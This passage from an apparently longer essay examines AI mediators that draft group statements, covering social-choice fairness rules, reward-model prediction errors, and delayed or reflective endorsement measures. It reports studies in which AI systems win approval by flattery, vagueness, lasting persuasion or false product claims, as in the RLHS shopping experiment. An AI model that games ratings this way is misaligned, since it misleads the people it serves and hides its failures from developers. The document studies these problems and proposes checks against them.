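The large lead over the Habermas Machine in the first column may come partly from the choice of models. The same small Llama model wrote the new statements, guided the search and scored the results. The original Habermas Machine used a different model, whose style alone would make its text more surprising to Llama. In the second column, which covers different questions, Google's Gemma model wrote the statements and Llama only scored them. Most of beam search's lead disappeared, and choosing the best of five ordinary drafts beat it. When GPT-4.1 ranked six methods on each participant's behalf, beam search's average worst rank was 5.07, only slightly better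 than the Habermas procedure's 5.40.

The published statements raise a more serious doubt about the measure. One group of five participants discussed whether we are living in a golden age of democracy, and two of them said yes. The beam-search statement begins, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy", although beam search had the best worst-case score on this question.

Averaging over tokens helps to explain this, because a single word can reverse a statement's meaning and hardly affect its score. Suppose the model simulating one of those two participants gives the word "not" a probability of 1 percent. In a forty-token statement, that raises the perplexity by about 12 percent compared with a word the model was certain of.

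Rewarding low perplexity may also favor generic text, because stock phrases are unsurprising to everybody. In a test with 41 residents' suggestions for Bowling Green, Kentucky, the beam-search statement scored 3.29 and called for better roads and transport and a community that is welcoming to all. A statement from the Habermas procedure scored much worse, at 14.08, but called for traffic cameras, more arts education and protection for renters. This is one example, and the beam-search statement did mention housing and mental health. Finite lookahead didn't reliably prevent hedging either. Its statement on democracy concludes that the situation is "complex and multifaceted".

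### Several statements instead of one

Another option is to produce several statements instead of one text meant to satisfy everybody. *Generative Social Choice*, which Fish, Gölz and colleagues first released in 2023, describes a system that returns a slate of *k* statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

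The slate has to satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. A group has a valid complaint if it contains at least *n*/*k* people, and there is some statement α and some rating θ such that

*u*ᵢ(α) ≥ θ and *u*ᵢ(assigned statement) < θ for everyone in the group.

Twenty people have a complaint if they all rate their assigned statements below 5 and would all give the same other statement at least a 5. A slate satisfies the condition if no group has such a complaint.

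The method asks the model for the statement that any group of 20 people in the pool would like best, judged by the lowest rating within the group. It assigns the statement to those 20, removes them from the pool and repeats. To see why this works, suppose 20 people would all rate a statement α at least 5. When the method first removes one of them, all 20 are still in the pool, so α was available. Everyone assigned to the statement it chose, including that person, must therefore rate it at least 5. The group would have a complaint only if all 20 rated their assigned statements below 5, so it has none.

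Fish and colleagues chose balanced justified representation partly to avoid vagueness. In their example, each of two people has a specific statement that she rates 3 and the other person rates 0, and both people rate two blander statements 2. Other well-known fairness conditions add up each person's ratings across the slate, so they favor the two bland statements, which give each person a total of 4 rather than 3. Balanced justified representation depends on how well each person's single best-matched statement represents her, so it favors the two specific ones. It is the only rule discussed here whose designers built a preference for specific statements into the definition of fairness.

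They tested the method on abortion, with 100 Americans supplying opinions and another 100 judging the slate of five statements. Three statements supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of hardship. When the researchers matched the judges to statements in equal groups, 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

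This is better evidence of representation than most endorsement ratings, because real people judged how well the statement captured their own viewpoint. However, the researchers used the judges' own ratings to find the best match, which somewhat inflates the figure. It is unclear how much the fairness method contributed. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked for five statements, 78 of the 100 judges gave those top ratings. The largest group with a possible complaint had five people for the fair slate and nine for the simple one, both well short of the 20 needed. Most of the benefit seems to have come from writing several statements.

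A slate can show a council what residents think, including where they disagree, but it doesn't produce a compromise that the council could adopt. Somebody still has to write a single text or choose between the statements to get one.

#### What happens when predictions are wrong

The proof assumes the model predicts every rating correctly and always finds the best statement. In Fish and colleagues' tests, predictions differed from the real ratings by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, though when two ratings differed, the predictions ordered them correctly 87 percent of the time.

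Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia calculated how such errors weaken the guarantee in a 2025 sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. Suppose predictions can be wrong by up to β points, and the model can overestimate people's ratings of the statements it writes by up to δ points. A group has a guaranteed remedy only if its members would rate another statement more than 2β + δ points above the ones they were assigned. The prediction error counts twice because the method can underrate a good statement and overrate a bad one. If β and δ are both 1 on a six-point scale, people could be left with a statement they rate 2 when one they would rate 5 was possible.

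Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer a better guarantee given errors of this kind. Mistakes about how many people support a statement, or about how long the best statement needs to be, weaken the guarantee further by requiring a larger group. In simulations with random errors, the method did much better than this worst case.

The researchers also found that language models predicting people's ratings tended to wrongly favor short, generic statements. They therefore had the model separately score how many of a person's specific points a statement included, and deducted up to one point from the predicted rating of statements that left them out. This is some of the clearest evidence that predicted approval can reward vagueness, although the bias came from a prompted GPT-4o model, not a reward model trained on people's ratings.

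Even with their correction, some statements were uninformative. The system divides up words instead of statements, so an opinion held by 90% of people gets 90% of the text. In a test with 80 reviews of a contraceptive pill and a limit of 160 words, or two per reviewer, the slate was proportional but not very useful to a doctor. It had fourteen short entries, including one that read only "Disappointing" and two that said almost the same thing.

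### Fair shares of a mistaken prediction

All of these rules set how much each person's predicted approval counts, so they pass on errors in the predictions even when they give everyone an equal say. Suppose the ratings in the three-statement example are predictions, and the reward model has overrated the vague statement by one point, predicting 5 when everyone would actually rate it 4. The vague statement wins on both the mean and the product of the predicted ratings. If the ratings were correct, the compromise would win on both the mean (4.8 to 4.0) and the product (1,944 to 1,024).

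Errors of this kind may be largest for people with unusual opinions, because a reward model has fewer such opinions to learn from. These are the people fairness rules are supposed to protect. A veto right does little for Dee if the mediator uses it on her behalf to block a statement she would have liked.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants vote on the finished slate alongside statements written by other participants. The organizers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a valid complaint. Real votes would catch a reward model that had misjudged people, and the human-written alternatives would make it harder for the generator to limit the group's choices. But these votes, like other ratings given after reading, could still reflect persuasion.

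## Measuring endorsement after reflection

Participants usually rate a group statement soon after reading it, before they have seen its consequences. One proposed remedy is to reward statements that people still accept on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement by the preferences a person holds later. Endorsement is high if she is still content with what happened, and low if she would now prefer an alternative that was readily available. The result depends on when someone asks her, since she might endorse a statement after a day and regret it after a year.

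Under this definition, the person's later self judges the mediator, so a mediator that permanently converted Eve to its view would get a perfect score, as would the system that turned Bob into a contented believer in conspiracy theories. The extent to which reflection helps against quiet persuasion therefore depends on how quickly the persuasion fades and what else researchers measure.

### Considered opinions

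The idea that considered opinions deserve more weight than immediate ones has a long history in democratic theory. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls because ordinary polls record what people happen to think when asked. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of the public answers questions about an issue, learns about it and discusses it in small groups, then answers the same questions again. Fishkin calls the result the public's "considered judgment", meaning what people would think if they had a better chance to consider the issue.

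Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that this is a hypothetical opinion, which the public doesn't hold. A statement could represent what Eve would think after a weekend of study and still misrepresent what she thinks now. The paper proposes two criteria for representing a group. Under the mirror criterion, people should be able to recognize themselves in the result. Under the reflective criterion, they should have weighed their own aims against other people's conflicting values. Most of the tools the paper reviews meet the mirror criterion, but few ask participants to reflect much.

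There may also be no settled view for reflection to uncover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews experiments in which people seem to construct their preferences when someone asks for them. For example, they choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90 percent survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10 percent mortality rate. If preferences work like this, different kinds of reflection will produce different answers, and none of them is simply the true one. An organizer can still choose between them according to which failure they are likely to expose:

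| When people rate the statement | What this should expose | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| After a delay | Flattery, and persuasion that fades | Persuasion that lasts |
| After reading the strongest objections | Vagueness and omissions | False claims that nobody in the group can check |
| After guided self-examination | Differences between the statement and a person's own reasons | Views that the guide encouraged |
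| After seeing consequences | False promises | Harmless-looking praise |

The version with objections has the least evidence, though it would be easy to test. Suppose Ann and Dee have both endorsed "Every road should have a speed limit that suits it." One objection is that this would let the council lower every limit, and another is that it would let the council lower none. After reading both, Ann and Dee should realize that they haven't agreed on anything.

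Objections could do more damage to a good compromise than to a vague statement, because a specific proposal gives critics more to attack. Organizers would have to count "this doesn't commit anyone to anything" as an objection. The Habermas Machine's critique round is already a short form of this kind of reflection, but participants write their critiques privately. Letting them read one another's critiques before they rate the statement would take only a few more minutes.

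### Showing people the consequences

The clearest evidence that later ratings make a better target comes from shopping advice. Someone who rates advice immediately is partly rating her own prediction of how it will turn out, which the adviser can influence. A chatbot that falsely says a television has 8K resolution may get a good rating because the customer doesn't yet know the claim is false.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changed the training so that the rating comes after the outcome. A language model simulates the customer's decision and what follows from it, such as whether the television has the feature she needs. The simulation gets its facts independently of what the chatbot said, so the chatbot cannot raise its rating by making the outcome sound better than it is. The paper's theoretical analysis shows this generally reduces the problem even if the simulation makes mistakes,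 because the chatbot cannot exploit them.

The researchers trained some small Llama models on immediate ratings and others on ratings given after simulated outcomes. Another language model played the customers. Then 200 people each used one of the resulting chatbots to shop for a product with a particular feature they needed. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase had that feature.

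| Measure (averages) | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score is −1 for buying something without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. The chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people much better.

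The consequences of a group statement are harder to establish than whether a television has 8K resolution. Researchers could adapt the method by having a language model play a council officer who reads the statement and chooses a policy. Participants would then see the policy and rate the statement again. The vague sentence about suitable limits could lead to almost any policy, and many participants would dislike the one chosen. The sentence about people who want children to get home safely would lead to a 20 mph limit in every town, and the participant who thought limits were mostly fine would see that the statement she had agreed to led to this policy.

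Simulating the policy's effects would be riskier. If the simulation invents a fall in road deaths, the simulation itself becomes a source of persuasion. The simulated officer also has to read the mediator's text, so confident wording could influence the officer's choice. This adaptation would therefore lose some of the independence that makes the original method work.

### What a delay can do

Waiting before asking people again is simpler, but what they do in the meantime seems to matter more than the time itself. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompted people to rate chatbot conversations when they happened, and again when a later email suggested they might have acted on the advice. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart.

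Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs of ratings and fell in 32 of those. Participants mostly said they revised their ratings because they had tried the advice, checked it elsewhere or thought again about what they had asked. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy and then learned that it had been repealed. Another said the repeated questions made her more aware of how affirming the chatbot was, which is a small sign that flattery can lose its appeal. The fall in trust is weak evidence, though, because it was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), the researchers tested five qualities, and all the ratings came from eight people.

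Someone who rates a statement about speed limits may rate it differently a week later even if she has heard nothing more about it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices in sessions spread over up to two weeks. People changed their answer roughly 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some seemed to have changed how they decided, for example by considering fewer factors, while others varied more or less at random. We can therefore learn little about a statement from a small drop in its endorsement after a week, unless endorsement of other statements dropped less.

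#### How long persuasion lasts

Persuasion by AI fades, but slowly. When Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted participants a month after a political conversation with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate change in opinion remained. In the longest follow-up, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2,782 people rated their views again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. There is no sign here that AI persuasion wears off sooner than human persuasion.

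Smaller studies also found lasting effects. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral ratings that lasted more than two weeks, though the groups were small and the evidence was clearer for downward shifts than for upward ones. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor was better than a textbook at correcting misconceptions at first. Two months later the difference had shrunk, though the tutor and the textbook both still had some effect.

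Follow-ups like these are rare. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), nearly all experiments measure opinions straight after the conversation. No published study seems to have asked people again days or weeks after an AI mediator wrote a statement for them, so we don't know whether the groups that Tessler and colleagues found less divided after mediation stayed that way.

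The fade rates still give a rough idea of how long a mediator's developer would have to wait before following up. In the earlier example, a draft that would have earned 4.5 on people's existing views got 5.5 by persuading them, and beat a draft that matched their views better and was rated 5. The persuasive draft wins as long as more than half of the persuasion remains, so a follow-up the next day would probably not change the result. If 40 percent remains after a month, the persuasive draft's rating falls to 4.9 and the better match wins. If persuasion had added two points at first, the persuasive draft would still be ahead after a month, at 5.3.

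These figures come from conversations, and the influence of a single group statement may fade at a different rate.

Waiting also won't necessarily lead people to doubt a false claim. In the experiments with the longest follow-up, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). If participants don't look anything up during the delay, a false claim about accidents may seem just as convincing afterward.

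### Thinking with a guide

A guide can get people to reconsider without a long wait. The largest experiment on this, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy in 391 groups of three. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and police use of live facial recognition.

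Before the discussion, each member of about a third of the groups spent seven minutes with a chatbot. It asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. The researchers told it to stay neutral and not to push anyone to change their mind. Members of other groups answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

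Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups on an index of discussion quality based on behavior such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. This gain is modest, equivalent to about 62 percent of the chatbot groups scoring above the median video group. Written reflection made no detectable difference. The chatbot's benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed beforehand, which are the groups that most need a mediator.

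The language model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to people who had picked up its way of reasoning. The researchers compared its scores with those of another model and with human checks of 108 messages, and found its scores reliable.

This is good evidence for reflecting before a discussion, but it doesn't show that ratings given after reflection are a better training signal. The participants didn't rate group statements, and the researchers didn't train a mediator on the participants' answers.

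#### From reflection to a reward model

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used reflection to build a reward model for each person. In their first study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully towards the others. Each person commented on a few examples. The system then guessed which features they cared about, such as whether the character stayed on its own land, and suggested others to consider. A language model used the whole conversation to predict that person's judgments of new examples.

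Its predictions were 68 percent accurate, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective exchange. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and accuracy was 65 percent with reflection and 53 percent without it. However, a simple model trained on 30 of each person's own judgments reached 79 percent in that study, so collecting more ratings can sometimes work better than making each rating more thoughtful.

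For a mediator, this approach would replace a short written opinion with a conversation of 16 to 18 minutes. The reward model would then have more information about each participant, which could help those whose first two sentences were careless or whose view is unusual.

But some of the improvement that Blair and colleagues measured may have come from the system moving people towards definitions it had proposed, which would make their judgments easier to predict. Several participants in the first study changed their idea of respect because of features the system had suggested, and they judged the test examples only after the conversation. Having people judge the same examples before and after the conversation would show how much of the improvement came from this influence.

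### Can the guide steer the result?

Li and colleagues' experiment is somewhat reassuring about steering. During the reflection stage, 30 percent of the people who talked to the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 percent of those who wrote alone and 17 percent of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, views in all three groups had shifted by about the same amount, 0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, and in the same directions. The researchers conclude that the chatbot did not systematically steer people.

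That is a reasonable conclusion about a chatbot with neutral instructions, but it depends on the discussion that followed. If a mediator collected ratings right after the guided conversation, they would reflect people's views when the chatbot had changed the most minds and nobody had yet argued back. Training a chatbot to raise those ratings could also make it less neutral.

Leaving people to reflect by themselves isn't safe either. Those who wrote alone ended up with slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video, which is what we would expect if people mostly use the time to find reasons for what they already think.

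A guide's influence can also last. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a reflective conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was just as large two weeks later. Most people would welcome that change, but its persistence shows that a delay before measuring endorsement wouldn't remove the effects of the reflection itself.

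Reflection can strengthen a view that someone never held. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 140 people in Sweden rated political proposals on a tablet. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. Some participants only had to confirm each answer, while others had to explain it. A week later, both groups' attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had explained them. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

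People may be even less likely to notice a swap when they care less about the subject. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot replies and then had to justify their choice. When the page secretly showed them the reply they had rejected instead, they noticed only 9 percent of the time. Asking participants why they endorsed a statement is therefore a poor check on whether they did.

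These results are a problem for mediators because a statement that begins "we believe" also attributes a view to its readers. If a guide asks Dee why she supports lower limits near schools, she may find reasons and end up supporting them. It would be better to show her the group statement next to the opinion she wrote before the mediation, and ask her how they differ. The mediator must not be able to edit her original opinion, since Strandberg and colleagues changed people's attitudes by altering this kind of record.

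### Dropouts and cost

Many people don't come back for later ratings. Of the 1,410 people in Keswani and colleagues' study, only 132 gave valid answers in all five sessions, and the researchers analyzed the 404 who did so in at least three. Retention was higher in the longest persuasion study, where about two thirds of participants returned.

Dropout can distort the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 of 100 participants endorse a statement and 40 reject it. If 80 percent of those who endorse it return for the follow-up but only 40 percent of those who reject it do, the follow-up will include 48 who endorse it and 16 who reject it, and endorsement will seem to have risen from 60 to 75 percent. This could easily happen in mediation, because people who feel misrepresented have less reason to return.

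Researchers can partly correct for this if they have everyone's first rating. They can give more weight to the opponents who return, which works as long as those opponents resemble the ones who left. They can also calculate the worst case by counting everyone who left as opposed, which gives 48 percent here. In the long persuasion study, people returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human, and the AI's advantage remained after similar corrections.

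Delayed ratings are affordable for a single comparison. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a team wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points between two kinds of statement. A standard rule of thumb gives

16 × 1.5² / 0.3² = 400

people for each kind. If two thirds return, the team needs to recruit about 1,200 people, or somewhat more because members of the same group influence one another. The 2022 DeepMind project recruited more than twice as many.

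Training a reward model entirely on delayed ratings would be much harder. The team would need ratings on many topics and would have to wait a month to find out whether each new version was better. Inconsistent answers would also weaken the model, and a developer might not notice. Wu found that randomly reversing between a sixth and a third of the preferences in the training data halved the strength of a reward model's signal but hardly changed its accuracy on the usual test.

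Delayed ratings therefore seem more useful for checking a mediator than for training it from scratch. A developer could train on immediate ratings, ask a random sample of participants to rate the statements again a month later, and look for features, such as praise or claims that no participant made, that are more common in statements that lose the most endorsement. The developer could then adjust the reward model to give statements with those features lower scores.

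### Comparing people who never saw the statement

Researchers need a comparison group to detect persuasion that lasts, because a delay alone can't reveal it. The earlier proposal to compare statements chosen for predicted approval with drafts picked at random should therefore include some groups that see no statement. Researchers would assign the groups at random. Everyone would write an opinion and rate the original proposal at the start, then rate it again a month later.

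If the winning statements still had a larger effect than the random drafts after a month, selecting for approval would have favored persuasion that lasts. The groups that saw no statement would show how much people's views change on their own or from writing an opinion. The studies of AI persuasion measure effects similarly, by comparing persuasive conversations with neutral ones.

The participants who had seen a statement could also reread their original opinion, then say whether the statement describes what they thought then and whether they agree with it now. Someone who agrees with the statement now but says it doesn't describe their original opinion may simply have learned something. But if many people answer this way, the statement changed the group's opinion when it was supposed to report it, and under a single endorsement rating that would count as a success.

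This design measures the average effect on a group, so it can't show whether a particular person was persuaded, or whether the argument that persuaded her was good. Somebody would still have to read the statement to check whether its claims were true and whether it presented them as arguments or as the group's existing beliefs.
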